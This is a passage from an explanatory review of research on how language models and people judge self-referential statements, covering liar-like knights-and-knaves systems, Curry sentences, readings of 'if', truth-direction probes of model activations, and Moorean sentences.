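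The changes largely cancelled out. Among the circular systems, 19 answers changed to INCONSISTENT and 19 changed from it. The difference from the grounded twins was 27 points in the batches and 31 points when the prompts ran separately. The overall tendency therefore seems reliable, but a single answer from one of these models is weak evidence of how it would judge the same system a second time.

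Another limitation is that Bae used only one prompt. It lists INCONSISTENT as one of four answers and explains when to use it, which may encourage models to look for contradictions. It also asks for a brief explanation, although a reliable solution requires checking several cases. Qwen wrote at length anyway, sometimes reaching the 4,096-token limit, and was the most accurate model on all three kinds of system. Its longer reasoning may explain this, but Qwen differs from the other models in many ways, and Bae draws no conclusion from the comparison.

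The experiment had no human participants, so it doesn't show whether people see phantom paradoxes in the same systems. People may show a similar effect with conditionals about a speaker's own honesty.

### Stronger models

No one seems to have repeated the experiment independently or tried it on stronger models. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* adds no new experiment. It reports a finding from the first version of Bae's paper, that prompts like the liar sentence led to more contradictory output, and suggests that such prompts strain a model's computation.

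Results on other puzzles suggest that the best models rarely mistake a solvable problem for an impossible one. In *Learning the Boundary of Solvability*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested models on both solvable and unsolvable problems, including mazes, number puzzles and competition mathematics. Gemini 3 solved 97.4% of the solvable problems, so it called at most 2.6% of them impossible. It also recognised 84% of the unsolvable ones. But none of these problems consisted of statements about one another's truth, and the grounded twins show that even small models can do well on puzzles without circular references.

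There is also evidence that strong models can misapply a familiar pattern. *The Riddle Riddle* (2026) compares riddles that depend on a trick with similar ones that contain no trick. GPT-5.4 answered 91% of the first kind correctly but only 44% of the second. On about two thirds of the riddles without a trick, it still reasoned as if there were one. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the only model tested that largely avoided this. Treating every circle of statements as a liar paradox would be a similar mistake, though riddles are a very different task and nobody has shown that models prone to one error are also prone to the other.

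Training might make models less likely to report contradictions that aren't there, but it could also make them overlook real ones. Peng and colleagues trained small Qwen3 models by rewarding them for solving a problem or recognising that it has no solution, and penalising them for calling a solvable problem unsolvable. The four-billion-parameter model improved from 43% to 69% on solvable problems and from 39% to 88% on unsolvable ones. But when the training included the penalty and no unsolvable problems, a smaller model's success rate at recognising unsolvable problems fell from 69% to 4%. Knights-and-knaves training sets normally contain only puzzles with a solution, so adding a penalty for falsely reporting a contradiction could have the same effect.

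## Curry sentences and other conditionals about the speaker's honesty

People, too, sometimes see a paradox in a sentence that has an ordinary solution. In experiments, most people judged "If I am a knave then snow is white" to be neither true nor false, although it is true on the textbook reading of "if". Whether they were wrong depends on what "if" means, and the Curry paradox also depends on this. Nobody seems to have tested language models on Curry sentences or on conditionals like the knave one, but studies have examined how models interpret ordinary conditionals.

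### The Curry argument line by line

Let K be the sentence "If K is true, then Germany borders China." The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the argument in six lines, which apply to K as follows:

1. Suppose that K is true.
2. Then things are as K says: if K is true, Germany borders China.
3. From lines 1 and 2, Germany borders China.
4. Line 3 relied on supposing that K is true. Without the supposition, what remains is: if K is true, Germany borders China.
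5. Line 4 is K itself, so K is true.
6. From lines 4 and 5, Germany borders China.

The argument doesn't depend on any facts about geography, so the same six lines would prove any statement. The logician Martin Löb published a version of the argument in 1955, alongside his theorem about provability, and credited it to a referee, who was Leon Henkin.

Philosophers disagree about which line fails. Tarski and others who keep classical logic restrict the principle behind lines 2 and 5, which allows any sentence to be exchanged with the claim that it is true. Other philosophers keep that principle and change the logic of "if". Line 3 uses the supposition twice, once to reach line 2 and once to apply it, and logicians such as Elia Zardini hold that a supposition made once cannot be used twice. Hartry Field accepts line 3 but rejects line 4, because on his theory a conclusion reached under a supposition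 does not always give a true conditional. David Ripley accepts the proof through line 5 and rejects only the last step. He argues that a person can coherently reject "Germany borders China", but not while also accepting K.

A solution to the liar may not help with Curry sentences. Priest's tolerance of contradictions does not block the Curry argument, because none of its six lines is a contradiction. He also needs an account of "if" that rules out one of those lines.

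If K is read as a material conditional, its equation is *x* = 1 − *x*(1 − *q*), where *q* is 1 if the second half is true and 0 if it is false. For Germany and China, *q* is 0 and the equation becomes *x* = 1 − *x*, the same as the liar's, because saying that K's truth would imply a falsehood amounts to denying K. Propagation then leaves K unknown. If *q* is 1, the equation becomes *x* = 1 and propagation makes K true in the first round.

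### A Curry sentence on the island

On the island of knights and knaves, someone says, "If I am a knight then I live in Emerald City." If this is a material conditional, a knave cannot say it, because the first half would be false, which would make the whole statement true. So the speaker is a knight, the statement is true, and the speaker lives in Emerald City.

This is the Curry argument again, but here it is sound because the listener starts from the fact that an islander said the sentence, and a knight from another city could not have said it. If the second half is plainly false, as in "If I am a knight then snow is black", no islander can say the sentence, just as no islander can say "I am a knave."

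Researchers train models on puzzles that contain sentences closely related to this one. In an example from *Warm Up Before You Train* (2025), Liam says, "Liam is a knight if and only if Luke is a knave." As with Jacob's remark about Oliver in Xie and colleagues' puzzle, the conclusion about the other man is the same whether the speaker is a knight or a knave. Here, Luke must be a knave, but Liam could be either. A model that reasons through this puzzle may well make a Curry-like inference, but a score for whole puzzles does not measure how often models get that step right.

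### How likely people think such conditionals are

Elqayam, Handley and Evans (2005), in *The Limits of Supposing*, asked 94 people with no formal training in logic about conditionals of this kind. Of these, 72 were students at the University of Plymouth and 22 were prospective students. Each question gave the numbers of two kinds of people in two cities and quoted one islander's conditional. Participants then judged how likely the islander was to be telling the truth or, in a separate question, lying.

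Everyone answered control questions about ordinary conditionals, such as "If I am a teacher then I live in Emerald City." Earlier research had found that people judge the probability of "if p then q" by the conditional probability of q given p, which here is the share of teachers who live in Emerald City. The material conditional has a different probability, because it is also true of everyone who is not a teacher.

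| Teachers in Emerald City | Teachers elsewhere | People with the other profession | Conditional probability | Probability of the material conditional | Average estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 50 | 800 | 75% | 95% | 55.4% |
| 150 | 50 | 8,000 | 75% | 99% | 55.4% |
| 150 | 450 | 400 | 25% | 55% | 37.2% |
| 150 | 450 | 4,000 | 25% | 90% | 31.5% |

The averages here follow the paper's text, in which items with a high conditional probability received the higher estimates. The paper's table shows the reverse, almost certainly because its row labels are swapped. The mistake may have come from a chart in the same paper that sorts the items by the number of people who would make the conditional false, so "low" there means a high conditional probability.

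People's estimates followed the conditional probability only loosely. The conditional probability fell by 50 points between the first two rows and the last two, while the average estimate fell by about 21. But the material conditional matches their estimates much less well. In the last row its probability is 90%, while people's average estimate was 31.5%.

About half the participants also saw conditionals that begin "If I am a knight". Elqayam and colleagues expected these to seem like ordinary conditionals because of the collapse illusion, people's tendency to treat "I am a knight" as simply true. With 300 knights in Emerald City and 100 knights elsewhere, for example, the predicted answer to "How likely is it that the speaker is a knight?" is 75%. Estimates again rose and fell with the conditional probability, consistent with this prediction.

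Under the island's rules and the material conditional, however, the answer is always 100%, because only a knight from Emerald City could have said the sentence. People either missed the Curry inference or did not think the question called for it. They may have judged how believable the claim was without considering who could make it. Elqayam and colleagues do not call this an error, because they think there are too many rival logics to set a standard.

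The other participants saw conditionals that begin "If I am a knave". The researchers expected reasoning to break down, so that people would give a 0% chance both that the speaker was telling the truth and that the speaker was lying. But the average estimates of truth were only about 10 points lower than in the "knight" group and still followed the conditional probability. Estimates of lying did not differ significantly between the groups.

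The "knave" group answered 0% more often on each question, after allowing for how often the same people answered 0% on the controls. Elqayam and colleagues conclude that some participants' reasoning broke down as predicted, while others ignored the paradoxical part and treated the conditional like any other. That is plausible, but they counted 0% answers to each question separately, so their analysis does not show how many people answered 0% to both questions about the same sentence.

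*On some limits of hypothetical thinking* (Elqayam, Handley and colleagues, 2008) reported two experiments. One used the Emerald City sentences. The other used speakers and topics that people already have beliefs about, such as a judge who says "If I am a knave then I enjoy pop music." In both, people gave the "knight" conditionals much the same estimates as the controls, but they believed a conditional much less when its first half called the speaker a knave.

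### A possible human phantom paradox

In earlier experiments, Elqayam asked for a verdict instead of a percentage. About 70% to 80% of responses to conditionals with a liar-type first half, such as "If I am a knave then snow is white", were "neither true nor false". This is a mistake if the conditional is read as material, because the true second half makes the whole sentence true. Propagation therefore settles the sentence in the first round, and the speaker must be a knight.

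Strictly, this answer means that neither a knight nor a knave could say the sentence. It corresponds to INCONSISTENT, the answer that Bae's four models wrongly gave for 45% of the circular systems with one solution. The human answers may be a counterpart of the phantom paradox, but no one seems to have compared the two findings.

The match is not exact, because Bae thinks that models report a contradiction when propagation cannot settle the truth values, and here it can. The human answers are closer to a side result, in which three of the four models often gave the same wrong verdict on English sentences that were false whatever the value of their self-referential part. In both cases, people and models may give the answer that suits a liar sentence on its own simply because the longer sentence contains one.

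A serious objection to calling the human answers mistakes is that the everyday "if" may not be the material conditional. *Conditional and Modal Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024) calls the material conditional a very poor approximation of "if" and gives two reasons. If the two were equivalent, "No student will fail if she studies hard" would imply that every student will study hard. The probability of "If this coin is flipped, it will land heads" would also rise as a flip became less likely, when it should stay at one half.

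*In Defence of the Material Conditional* (2026) argues that the material conditional captures lawlike conditionals, and that the absurd examples come from applying the wrong notion of truth. On this view, a conditional about barometers and storms is true because it holds throughout our theory of meteorology, not because of what happens on a particular day. But no law connects a speaker's honesty with the colour of snow, so this defence gives little reason to read the knave's sentence as a material conditional.

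Two other readings are common. "If you mow the lawn, I'll give you $50" usually suggests that you won't get the money if you don't mow, so people read "if" as "if and only if". People also tend to treat "If it rains I will take an umbrella" as irrelevant when it doesn't rain, which leaves it neither true nor false. The next table shows which islanders could say each of four sentences under each reading, assuming that no islander can say something that is neither true nor false.

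| Sentence | Material conditional | "If and only if" | No truth value when the first half is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| "If I am a knight then snow is white" | a knight | a knight or a knave | a knight |
| "If I am a knight then snow is black" | nobody | nobody | nobody |
| "If I am a knave then snow is white" | a knight | nobody | nobody |
| "If I am a knave then snow is black" | a knight or a knave | a knight or a knave | a knave |

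The third row supports the objection. On both alternative readings, a knave who said the sentence would be telling the truth, since both halves would be true. A knight would be saying something false on the "if and only if" reading and something without a truth value on the other. So neither could say it, and the 70% to 80% were right if they understood "if" in either of these ways.

In the fourth row, a knave says "If I am a knave then snow is black". The first half is true and the second is false, so the conditional is false on every reading in the table. A knave can therefore say it on any of them, and "neither" is always wrong. Yet according to Elqayam and colleagues, "neither" was the predominant answer to conditionals of this kind too, except among a minority who mostly answered "true". This is a better candidate for a human phantom paradox, although they give no separate percentage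 for these conditionals.

The same reasoning applies to the percentages. On all three readings, a knave from another city can say "If I am a knave then I live in Emerald City", so anyone who gives 0% for both telling the truth and lying has overlooked this possible speaker.

Elqayam and colleagues attribute these failures to memory load. To evaluate an "if" sentence, people suppose that its first half is true, and "I am a knave" requires further suppositions. Making these inside the first supposition may overload memory. A language model that can write down each case should have less of this trouble, but this is an untested guess.

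### How models read "if"

To judge a model's answer to the third sentence, we need to know how it interprets "if", and models differ in this. In *Tracing the ongoing emergence of human-like reasoning in Large Language Models*, Morosi, Pantelidou and colleagues (2026) compared 25 models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, with 313 people in four languages. In one item, Mary said "If Paul mows the lawn, he will get 50€", and nobody has mowed the lawn. The question is whether, based on what Mary says, Paul got the money. Reading "if" as "if and only if" gives the answer "no", while reading it as a material conditional leaves the question open.

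Other items used sentences like "If John is hungry, there is pizza in the oven", where the pizza is there whether or not John is hungry. People adjusted their interpretation to each sentence. Some models followed the material conditional perfectly and ignored what the speaker was suggesting, while others applied a single interpretation to every sentence. Neither a model's design nor whether it was a reasoning model predicted how well it did.

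Orth, Mondorf and Plank (2025), in *If Probable, Then Acceptable?*, asked four Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 models to rate the probability or acceptability of 144 conditionals from 0 to 100. Under the material conditional, a conditional should be more probable when its first half is unlikely. The models' ratings instead depended on the conditional probability (how probable the second half was given the first) and on whether the first half was relevant to the second. People's ratings depended on the same two factors, but more consistently. In prompts without examples, the larger Llama's rating rose by an estimated 65 points as the conditional probability went from zero to one, compared with 21 points for the larger Qwen. The larger Qwen rated conditionals with a supportive first half about 30 points higher than those with an irrelevant one, while the larger Llama rated them only about one point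 higher.

A conditional can seem odd when its two parts are unrelated, which makes it harder to interpret how a model responds to sentences about knaves and snow. Orth and colleagues use the example "If Mark is wearing socks, then his TV will be working", which seems odd even if the television is almost certain to work. A model might reject "If I am a knave then snow is white" for the same reason, without detecting that the sentence is about the speaker's honesty.

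Knights-and-knaves puzzles may also teach models a special use of "if". *Learning Stratified Policies for Inference-Time Objectives* (2026) uses puzzles with two islanders, whose statements can include "if" and "if and only if". A model trained on such puzzles is rewarded for treating "if" as the material conditional, so it could interpret the word one way in puzzles and another way in conversation. It would also never encounter a Curry sentence with a false second half, because these puzzles always have a solution.

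### Items for a direct test

No published experiment seems to report how models handle Curry sentences, though there are many reasons to expect trouble, including the word "if", the self-reference and the fame of the paradox. The four sentences in the table of readings would make a good first test. Each reading of "if" produces a different pattern of answers to them, so a model's answers would show which reading it was using, if it used one consistently.

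It would be best to ask two questions about each sentence, "Could a knight say this?" and "Could a knave say this?" This avoids offering "neither" as an answer, which some models seldom choose. *Neither True nor False* (2026) tested small open models on plural sentences that arguably lack a truth value, such as "The doors are open" when only some are. Without examples in the prompt, seven models answered "neither" to both sentences of a pair in at most 15% of cases. A different prompt raised the rate for one of them from 1% to 56%, so the answer can depend more on the wording of the instructions than on how the model judges the sentence.

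The second sentence, "If I am a knight then snow is black", is a real paradox on all three readings, so a model should answer "no" twice. A model that answered "no" twice for "If I am a knave then snow is black" would be reporting a phantom paradox on all three readings.

Each sentence also needs comparison versions. "I am a knight or snow is white" is equivalent to "If I am a knave then snow is white" on the material conditional, but has no "if". A model that answers the "or" version correctly but answers "no" twice to the "if" version is probably reading "if" differently rather than failing at self-reference. Testing "If I am a teacher then snow is white" would show how much of the effect comes from the two clauses being unrelated. Asking people the same questions would also provide the separate figures missing for the sentence about black snow.

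A further pair would test the Curry argument itself. In one, an islander says, "If I am a knight then the number of coins in this box is even." In the other, a printed card reads, "If this sentence is true then the number of coins in this box is even." The islander's remark proves that the number is even, on any of the three readings, because no islander could make it if the number were odd. The card doesn't prove this, since anyone can print such a sentence whatever is in the box. A model that has only learned to answer "Curry's paradox" would probably treat the two alike, and so would one that accepts all six lines of the argument.

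## What happens inside a model when it reads a circular statement

A model that wrongly calls a circular system inconsistent may have computed the right truth value but not used it, or it may never have computed one. Bae examined the four models' activations at the end of each question, before they wrote any reasoning. Bae could often read the correct value from the activations for grounded twins, the versions without a circle, but not for circular systems. However, a closer look at the same data counts against this difference as an apparent explanation of phantom paradoxes.

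### How to find a truth direction

A model's activations at one token in one layer are a list of numbers, usually several thousand. To look for a truth direction, a researcher gives the model many statements known to be true or false and records the list for each. The direction is the average list for the true statements minus the average list for the false ones.

If the lists had only two numbers, and the averages were (3, 1) for true statements and (1, 1) for false ones, the truth direction would be the difference, (2, 0). Multiplying each of a statement's numbers by the matching number in the direction and adding the results gives its score. The true average scores 6 and the false average scores 2, so the midpoint is 4. A new statement with activations (2.5, 7) scores 5, which puts it on the true side. Its second number doesn't affect the score because the two averages have the same second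 number.

Bae computed the directions from 128 claims about sums, half of them wrong, such as "the sum of 35 and 34 equals 70". These claims have nothing to do with speakers or circles, so the directions could not simply pick up the wording of the circular systems. But a direction consists of thousands of numbers, so one computed from only 128 examples can fit them by accident. Bae therefore divided the claims into eight groups, computed the direction from seven and scored the eighth, and repeated this until every group had been left out.

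The usual measure of success is the AUC (area under the curve), the probability that a randomly chosen true statement scores higher than a randomly chosen false one. An AUC of 1 is perfect, 0.5 is chance, and 0 means every false statement scores higher than every true one. Bae used a layer only if its AUC on the left-out sums was at least 0.90 and none of 1,000 random shufflings of the labels gave an AUC as high. The first layer to pass was the 20th of 42 in Gemma 2 9B and the 21st of 80 in Llama 3.3 70B. Each model's best layer reached about 0.98 or 0.99.

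### Information that a model may not use

A probe can read a property from a model's activations even if nothing later in the model depends on that property, just as a listener can judge a car's speed from its engine noise even though the noise does not move the car.

A probe can also detect something that merely correlates with truth. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained probes on statements such as "The city of Paris is in France." In Llama 3.1 8B, these probes were almost perfect from the fourth layer on. But on negated statements such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia", the probes from layers 4 to 10 had an AUC near 0, so they mistook true statements for false ones and vice versa. They may have learned to detect whether the city and country match, which makes the plain statement true and the negated one false. Probes trained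 on plain statements also worked on negated ones only in the middle layers.

To show that a model uses a truth direction, a researcher has to push the activations along that direction and check whether the model's answer changes. Bae did not do this with the circular systems.

A failed probe is also inconclusive. The model may store the value in a form that a single direction doesn't capture, or compute it later, while writing its reasoning.

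### Truth values in circular systems

For statements about true and false utterances, the AUC for the queried value ranged from 0.69 to 0.85 across the four models on grounded twins, but only from 0.44 to 0.51 on circular systems. Bae predicted this difference before looking at any activations from the main experiment. The twins have the same correct answers as the circular systems, so the difference cannot come from one set having more true statements.

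To compare individual pairs, Bae reversed the sign of the truth score when the correct answer was FALSE, so a higher number always means a stronger signal for the correct answer. On average, this signal was 0.31 standard deviations stronger for grounded twins than for circular systems. The difference was 0.67 for Gemma and about 0.2 for each of the other models. One standard deviation here is the typical spread of scores among sums with the same truth value.

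An obvious explanation of phantom paradoxes is that the model fails to find a truth value and therefore treats the statements as contradictory. If so, any change to the system that leaves the value just as hard to read should leave the false reports about as common. The next table compares each kind of twin with the circular systems.

| Twin | Stronger signal for the correct value (standard deviations) | 95% confidence interval | Fewer INCONSISTENT answers (percentage points) |
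|---|---|---|---|
| All 56 grounded twins | 0.31 | 0.16 to 0.47 | 31.0 |
| 27 grounded twins whose answer settles in one round | 0.61 | 0.38 to 0.86 | 31.0 |
| 29 grounded twins that need more rounds | 0.03 | −0.11 to 0.18 | 31.0 |
| Constraint twins | 0.09 | −0.04 to 0.23 | 36.4 |

Nearly all of the difference in readability came from the 27 twins in which propagation settles the answer in the first round. In the other 29, the value was hardly more readable than in the circular systems. Yet removing the circle reduced false reports by 31.0 points in both groups, so the models must have responded to something about the circular systems other than the lack of a readable value.

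Bae divided the twins this way only after seeing the main results, and the interval for the 29 twins does not exclude a small difference in readability. But a difference that small could hardly explain a behavioural effect as large as the one in the other group.

The constraint twins, which list the same conditions without any speakers, gave a similar result. Bae had predicted that their activations would resemble those of the grounded twins, but the constraint twins' values were about as hard to read as those in the circular systems, although the models rarely called these twins inconsistent. This comparison is weaker, partly because the models rarely call any list of conditions inconsistent and because changing the format can shift the truth scores.

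An intermediate version of Bae's paper concluded that phantom paradoxes need both statements about truth and an unreadable value. The 29 slower twins seem to have both, so the two together are not enough. It is hard to test with these systems whether an unreadable value is necessary, because values in the circular systems could be read only at chance level in every model. Within the circular systems, the relation between signal strength and the model's verdict also varied from model to model.

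### How far truth directions generalise

The probe may be causing the trouble with the slower twins. Bae's sums each need one addition, but Poulis and colleagues found that truth directions become much less reliable when a statement takes several steps to check.

One study varied the number of steps in arithmetic and in claims about cities. A probe trained on equations with one operation, such as "37 + 15 = 52", worked well on new equations of that kind, less well on equations with two operations, and worst on those with three. A probe trained on two operations also did poorly on three, with an AUC below 0.65.

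A probe trained on easy claims may fail on harder ones because the model's activations lack the relevant information or because the direction the probe learned doesn't capture it. Claims about cities can separate these two explanations. Checking "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in France: Paris, Marseille" takes only two facts, while checking the same kind of claim about five cities requires counting. In layer 25 of Llama 3.1 8B, a probe trained on two-city claims had an AUC of 0.57 on five-city claims, but one trained on five-city claims reached 0.82. The layer therefore contained the information, but the direction learned from two-city claims didn't capture it.

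The same could be true of Bae's slower twins, and even the circular systems. Computing a new direction from some of the slower twins and testing it on the rest would help settle this. If the new direction worked, one could then try it on the circular systems.

Arithmetic was otherwise a reasonable starting point. Poulis and colleagues trained probes on one-operation equations, and in the same layer these probes had an average AUC of 0.96 on simple claims about cities, including negated claims and pairs joined by "and". Bae's choice to keep the prompt format constant was also sensible. When Poulis and colleagues put the question "Is the following correct?" before each claim, the truth direction for simple facts was almost at right angles to the earlier one in some layers.

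According to Poulis and colleagues, three other recent studies found limits. Yuntai Bao and colleagues reported in 2025 that truth directions carry over well to simple logical transformations of a statement but less well to complex question-and-answer tests. Patrick Haller and colleagues found in 2025 that the probes become less reliable when the wording differs from their training data. Zhuofan Josh Ying and colleagues proposed in 2026 that some truth directions are general and others are specific to one kind of truth, such as empirical, logical or fictional.

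The four models that Poulis and colleagues tested all have fewer than ten billion weights, and none is a reasoning model. The harder statements in their tests are also longer, so length may explain some of the decline. Despite these limits, a truth direction is better evidence about simple facts than about a chain of statements, which may partly explain Bae's chance-level result for circular systems.

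### Two failed predictions

Bae also predicted two signs that a model was having difficulty with an unsettled value. The first was that the last third of the layers, if they were still revising the value, would change the activations more for circular systems than for grounded twins. On average, the changes were practically the same size for both (p = 0.73). A secondary comparison with the perplexity-matched controls found larger changes for circular systems, but it covered only the true-and-false wording and used few systems for Qwen.

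The second prediction was about attention, the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier tokens when it processes a later one. Bae estimated how many independent patterns there were in the attention from the last 32 tokens of the prompt, and expected more for circular systems. Circular systems had slightly fewer on average, and the difference was too consistent to be chance. Only Llama 3.2 11B had more, as predicted.

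A classifier that combined 15 measurements of truth scores, layer changes and attention could tell circular systems from their grounded twins almost perfectly within each model. Differences in wording may have helped, because the grounded version replaces some references with constants. Bae then tested the classifier on each model after training it on the other three. Its AUC was 0.98 for the larger Llama and 0.96 for Qwen, but 0.32 for the smaller Llama and 0.05 for Gemma, where it nearly always picked the wrong member of the pair. Rescaling the measurements raised the last two figures to 0.69 and 0.62, so part of the failure came from how the classifier combined data from different models. Still, the four models do not seem to share a clear internal signature of circularity.

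### The paper's first version

The first version of Bae's paper, *When Self-Reference Fails to Close*, made much larger claims about activations. It reported that paradoxes, endless regresses and similar prompts disturb a model's internal dynamics, and attributed this to "non-closing truth recursion", an evaluation that never ends.

The study used 106 measures of each model's activity, though 27 were unavailable for the largest model. Of the 397 combinations of a measure and a model, 281 differed significantly between paradoxical prompts and harmless self-referential ones. The most prominent difference was that attention was more spread out for the paradoxical prompts than for ordinary ones, by about three or four standard deviations in three of the four models.

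But the prompts also differed in subject and wording. When Bae compared pairs of prompts that differed by a single word, only 42 of 387 combinations showed a significant difference. So many of the differences in the larger set probably had causes other than the paradox.

The measure of contradictory output was also crude. A program flagged any response that contained both affirmative and negative expressions, which was 36% to 63% of the responses to paradoxical prompts. The program could easily flag a correct explanation of the liar, since the explanation has to consider both truth values.

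In this version, Bae did intervene on Qwen, replacing one layer's output on a self-referential prompt with its output on a nearly identical ordinary prompt. In 4 of 20 cases, doing this at at least one layer removed the contradiction from the response. Bae took this as initial evidence that the activations contribute to the contradictions. But if the replacement covered the whole prompt, all later layers were in effect processing the ordinary prompt, so it should have worked much more often. It usually failed, which suggests that many of the flagged responses did not depend on the word that differed between the prompts.

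The theory behind the first version was an analogy with undecidable problems about multiplying matrices, which no algorithm can solve in every case. Bae called it a conjecture. In the revised paper, the mathematics describes only the puzzles, and Bae does not assume that a model's layers carry out that mathematics.

The revised paper keeps the central idea that self-reference causes trouble mainly when evaluation never settles. It still measures attention, though somewhat differently. With closely matched twins, it finds a very small average decrease in attention spread instead of the earlier large increase. It drops the intervention and the claims about unstable dynamics, and its main evidence is the models' answers.

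### Coherent and incoherent statements in Gemma 3

Lee instead looked for a difference between coherent and incoherent statements, regardless of their truth value, using the 85 statements from the classification test. For each layer of Gemma 3 4B, Lee trained a linear probe on the activations at the last token of the prompt. Lee kept the standard version of each case, its rewordings and its control on the same side of any split between training and test data, so no probe was trained on one version of the liar and tested on another.

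The probe's balanced accuracy was at chance (0.50) at the model's input, rose to 0.69 at layer 12 and peaked at 0.79 at layer 18 of 34. Classifiers that used only the length of the prompt or the words and letters of the statement scored between 0.49 and 0.54. The activations therefore contained information that these simple features of the text did not.

However, the probe may have detected resemblance to famous puzzles rather than coherence. All 17 coherent statements were controls, and all 68 incoherent ones were well-known puzzles or rewordings of them, so a probe that detected only this resemblance could get the same score. The poor results from words and letters do not rule this out, because a model can recognise a famous puzzle in new words. Lee acknowledges the problem and recommends statement pairs that avoid it.

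The probe scored higher than Gemma's own answers, which had a balanced accuracy of 0.67, but the difference between puzzles and controls may explain its advantage. The higher score is therefore not enough to conclude that Gemma had information that its answers didn't reflect.

A second probe predicted the model's own verdict with a score of 0.92 at layer 17, which suggests that the verdict was largely formed halfway through the layers. But the model called only 12 of the 85 statements coherent, and the score ranged from 0.75 to 1.00 depending on which cases Lee held back for testing.

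Lee also used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a model's activations as a combination of a few features. This one had 16,384 features, of which about 11 were active for a typical statement. One feature was active for only three of the paradoxes (9%) and for nothing else, and those three could all be versions of the same paradox. Another was active for 25% of the paradoxes and 6% to 8% of the other kinds of statement. With so many features and so few statements, some would look selective by chance, and Lee presents these features only as candidates for further study.

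### "False" and "no truth value"

No published experiment seems to have shown that a model represents a statement without a truth value differently from a false one. Lee's probe cannot show this because the incoherent group contains both contradictions and paradoxes. For example, "The object is entirely red and not red" is plainly false, but the probe had to put it in the same group as the liar. A later version of Lee's paper is titled *Falsehood and Impossibility Are Different Directions in an AI's Representation of Language*. But a statement that describes something impossible is still normally false, so this distinction does not separate false statements from those without a truth value either.

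The chance-level AUC for circular systems is not evidence of a third category either. AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so it could be 0.5 whether the circular statements all scored as false, all scored as true, or all scored near the middle. These systems also have exactly one consistent assignment of truth values, so a model that represented their statements as having no truth value would be wrong under the rules in the prompt.

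In a side result of Bae's, the ungrounded sentence in each of the 16 English pairs scored lower on truth than the grounded one in all four models, even when the correct value of both was true. The ungrounded sentences therefore looked somewhat more like false ones. But the sentences in a pair also differ in content, and a low score doesn't prove that a model takes a sentence to be false, just as a large N400 doesn't prove that a person does.

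The closest thing to a third category comes from Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad's *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025). They trained probes to sort statements into true, false and neither, and found a distinct signal for "neither" across 16 open models. They define a statement as "neither" if the model's knowledge supports neither the statement nor its negation. A claim that an invented town is in Norway would be an example.

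That signal is about missing knowledge, but a person who understands the liar sentence isn't missing any information about it, and learning more facts would not give it a truth value. One could apply Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad's probes to liar sentences, truth-tellers and ordinary false self-referential sentences, such as "This sentence has nine words." If the liar scored as "neither", one would still need to check whether the model was treating it like a fact it had never learned.

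## What a speaker can consistently say about its own beliefs and errors

A speaker can say "I may be wrong" without paradox, even though the remark is about the speaker's own statements, much as a liar sentence is about itself. But as the philosopher G. E. Moore pointed out in 1942, nobody can sensibly say "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is", even though it may be true. In 2026 experiments, people and most of the language models tested judged such Moorean sentences worse than ordinary sentences but better than contradictions.

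### Why a true sentence can be absurd to assert

It sometimes rains without Robin knowing, and then "It is raining, but Robin doesn't believe that it is" is true. Anyone else can say so, and Robin can say the same about yesterday or suppose it for the sake of argument. A problem arises only when she asserts it about herself in the present tense, even though she is describing the same situation.

Moore's explanation is that people who assert something imply that they believe it. Robin implies that she believes it is raining when she asserts the first half of the sentence, then denies believing it in the second half. Her sentence is consistent, but it conflicts with what she implies by asserting it. If she is only reading the sentence aloud from a worksheet, she implies nothing about her beliefs, so there is no conflict.

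The sentence is also strange to believe, even without saying it aloud. If Robin believes the whole sentence, then she believes that it is raining, which makes the second half false and so the whole sentence false. The sentence can be true, and Robin can perhaps believe it, but it can't be true while she believes it.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Paradoxes* discusses a self-referential sentence from Buridan with the same property: "You do not believe this sentence." If you believe it, it is false, and if you don't, it is true, so you get it wrong either way. Unlike the liar, it has a consistent truth value once your beliefs are settled, and anyone else who knows your beliefs can work out what it is.

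### How people judge Moorean sentences

*Moore perspective-taking* (Van Elswyk and Rubio-Fernández, 2026) reports six experiments with 600 participants in all. Participants found "It is raining, but I don't think that" less acceptable than "It is raining, but it's okay" and more acceptable than "It is raining, but it isn't". The order was the same when the speaker was ChatGPT. This doesn't show that the participants thought ChatGPT had beliefs, since they may judge any first-person statement the same way, whoever makes it.

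People accept these sentences more readily when the first half can express someone else's point of view. "The train arrives at noon, but I think it won't" is easier to accept, presumably because the first half repeats the timetable. Even then, people found such sentences less acceptable than ordinary ones. Van Elswyk and Rubio-Fernández conclude that the oddness comes from mindreading, the everyday habit of working out what other people think.

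Pascale Willemsen and Lucien Baumgartner tested whether the same holds for moral statements. According to the abstract in Bauer (2026), *Talk*, they asked 1,200 participants about sentences such as "Murder is wrong but I don't disapprove of it". Participants found it largely acceptable to call an action wrong without disapproving of it. So assertion seems to be tied more tightly to belief than moral judgement is to disapproval.

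### Twelve models and a side gate

Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Assertion and Belief*, published the first test of Moorean sentences on language models in October 2026. They used Claude Haiku 5.5 and eleven open models from the Qwen3.5, K2-Horizon and Gemma 4 families, which have between 3.7 and 36 billion weights. Each model ran once with its reasoning trace switched off and once with it on. From each of 200 propositions, such as "The side gate is closed", the researchers made three sentences:

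- Coherent: "The side gate is closed, but that's okay."
- Moorean: "The side gate is closed, but I don't believe that."
- Contradiction: "The side gate is closed, but it isn't."

The prompt attributed the sentence to a speaker called Robin and asked, in one of five wordings, whether what Robin says makes sense. Overall, the models answered "yes" most often for the coherent sentences and least often for the contradictions, with the Moorean sentences in between. Willemsen and Baumgartner had found the same order in people. Asking for a rating from 1 to 7 gave similar results.

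Haiku with reasoning was the only exception to this order. In the traces that Zheng and colleagues analysed, it rejected every Moorean sentence presented without context, so it could not rank contradictions lower. Reasoning made every model family stricter, but by very different amounts. Qwen and Haiku rejected the Moorean sentences when they reasoned, while K2 and Gemma still accepted them about half the time.

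Some of those acceptances may be due to the prompt. The paper describes Robin as "sincerely" making the statement, but the prompt in its appendix leaves that word out, so a model could reasonably take Robin to be joking.

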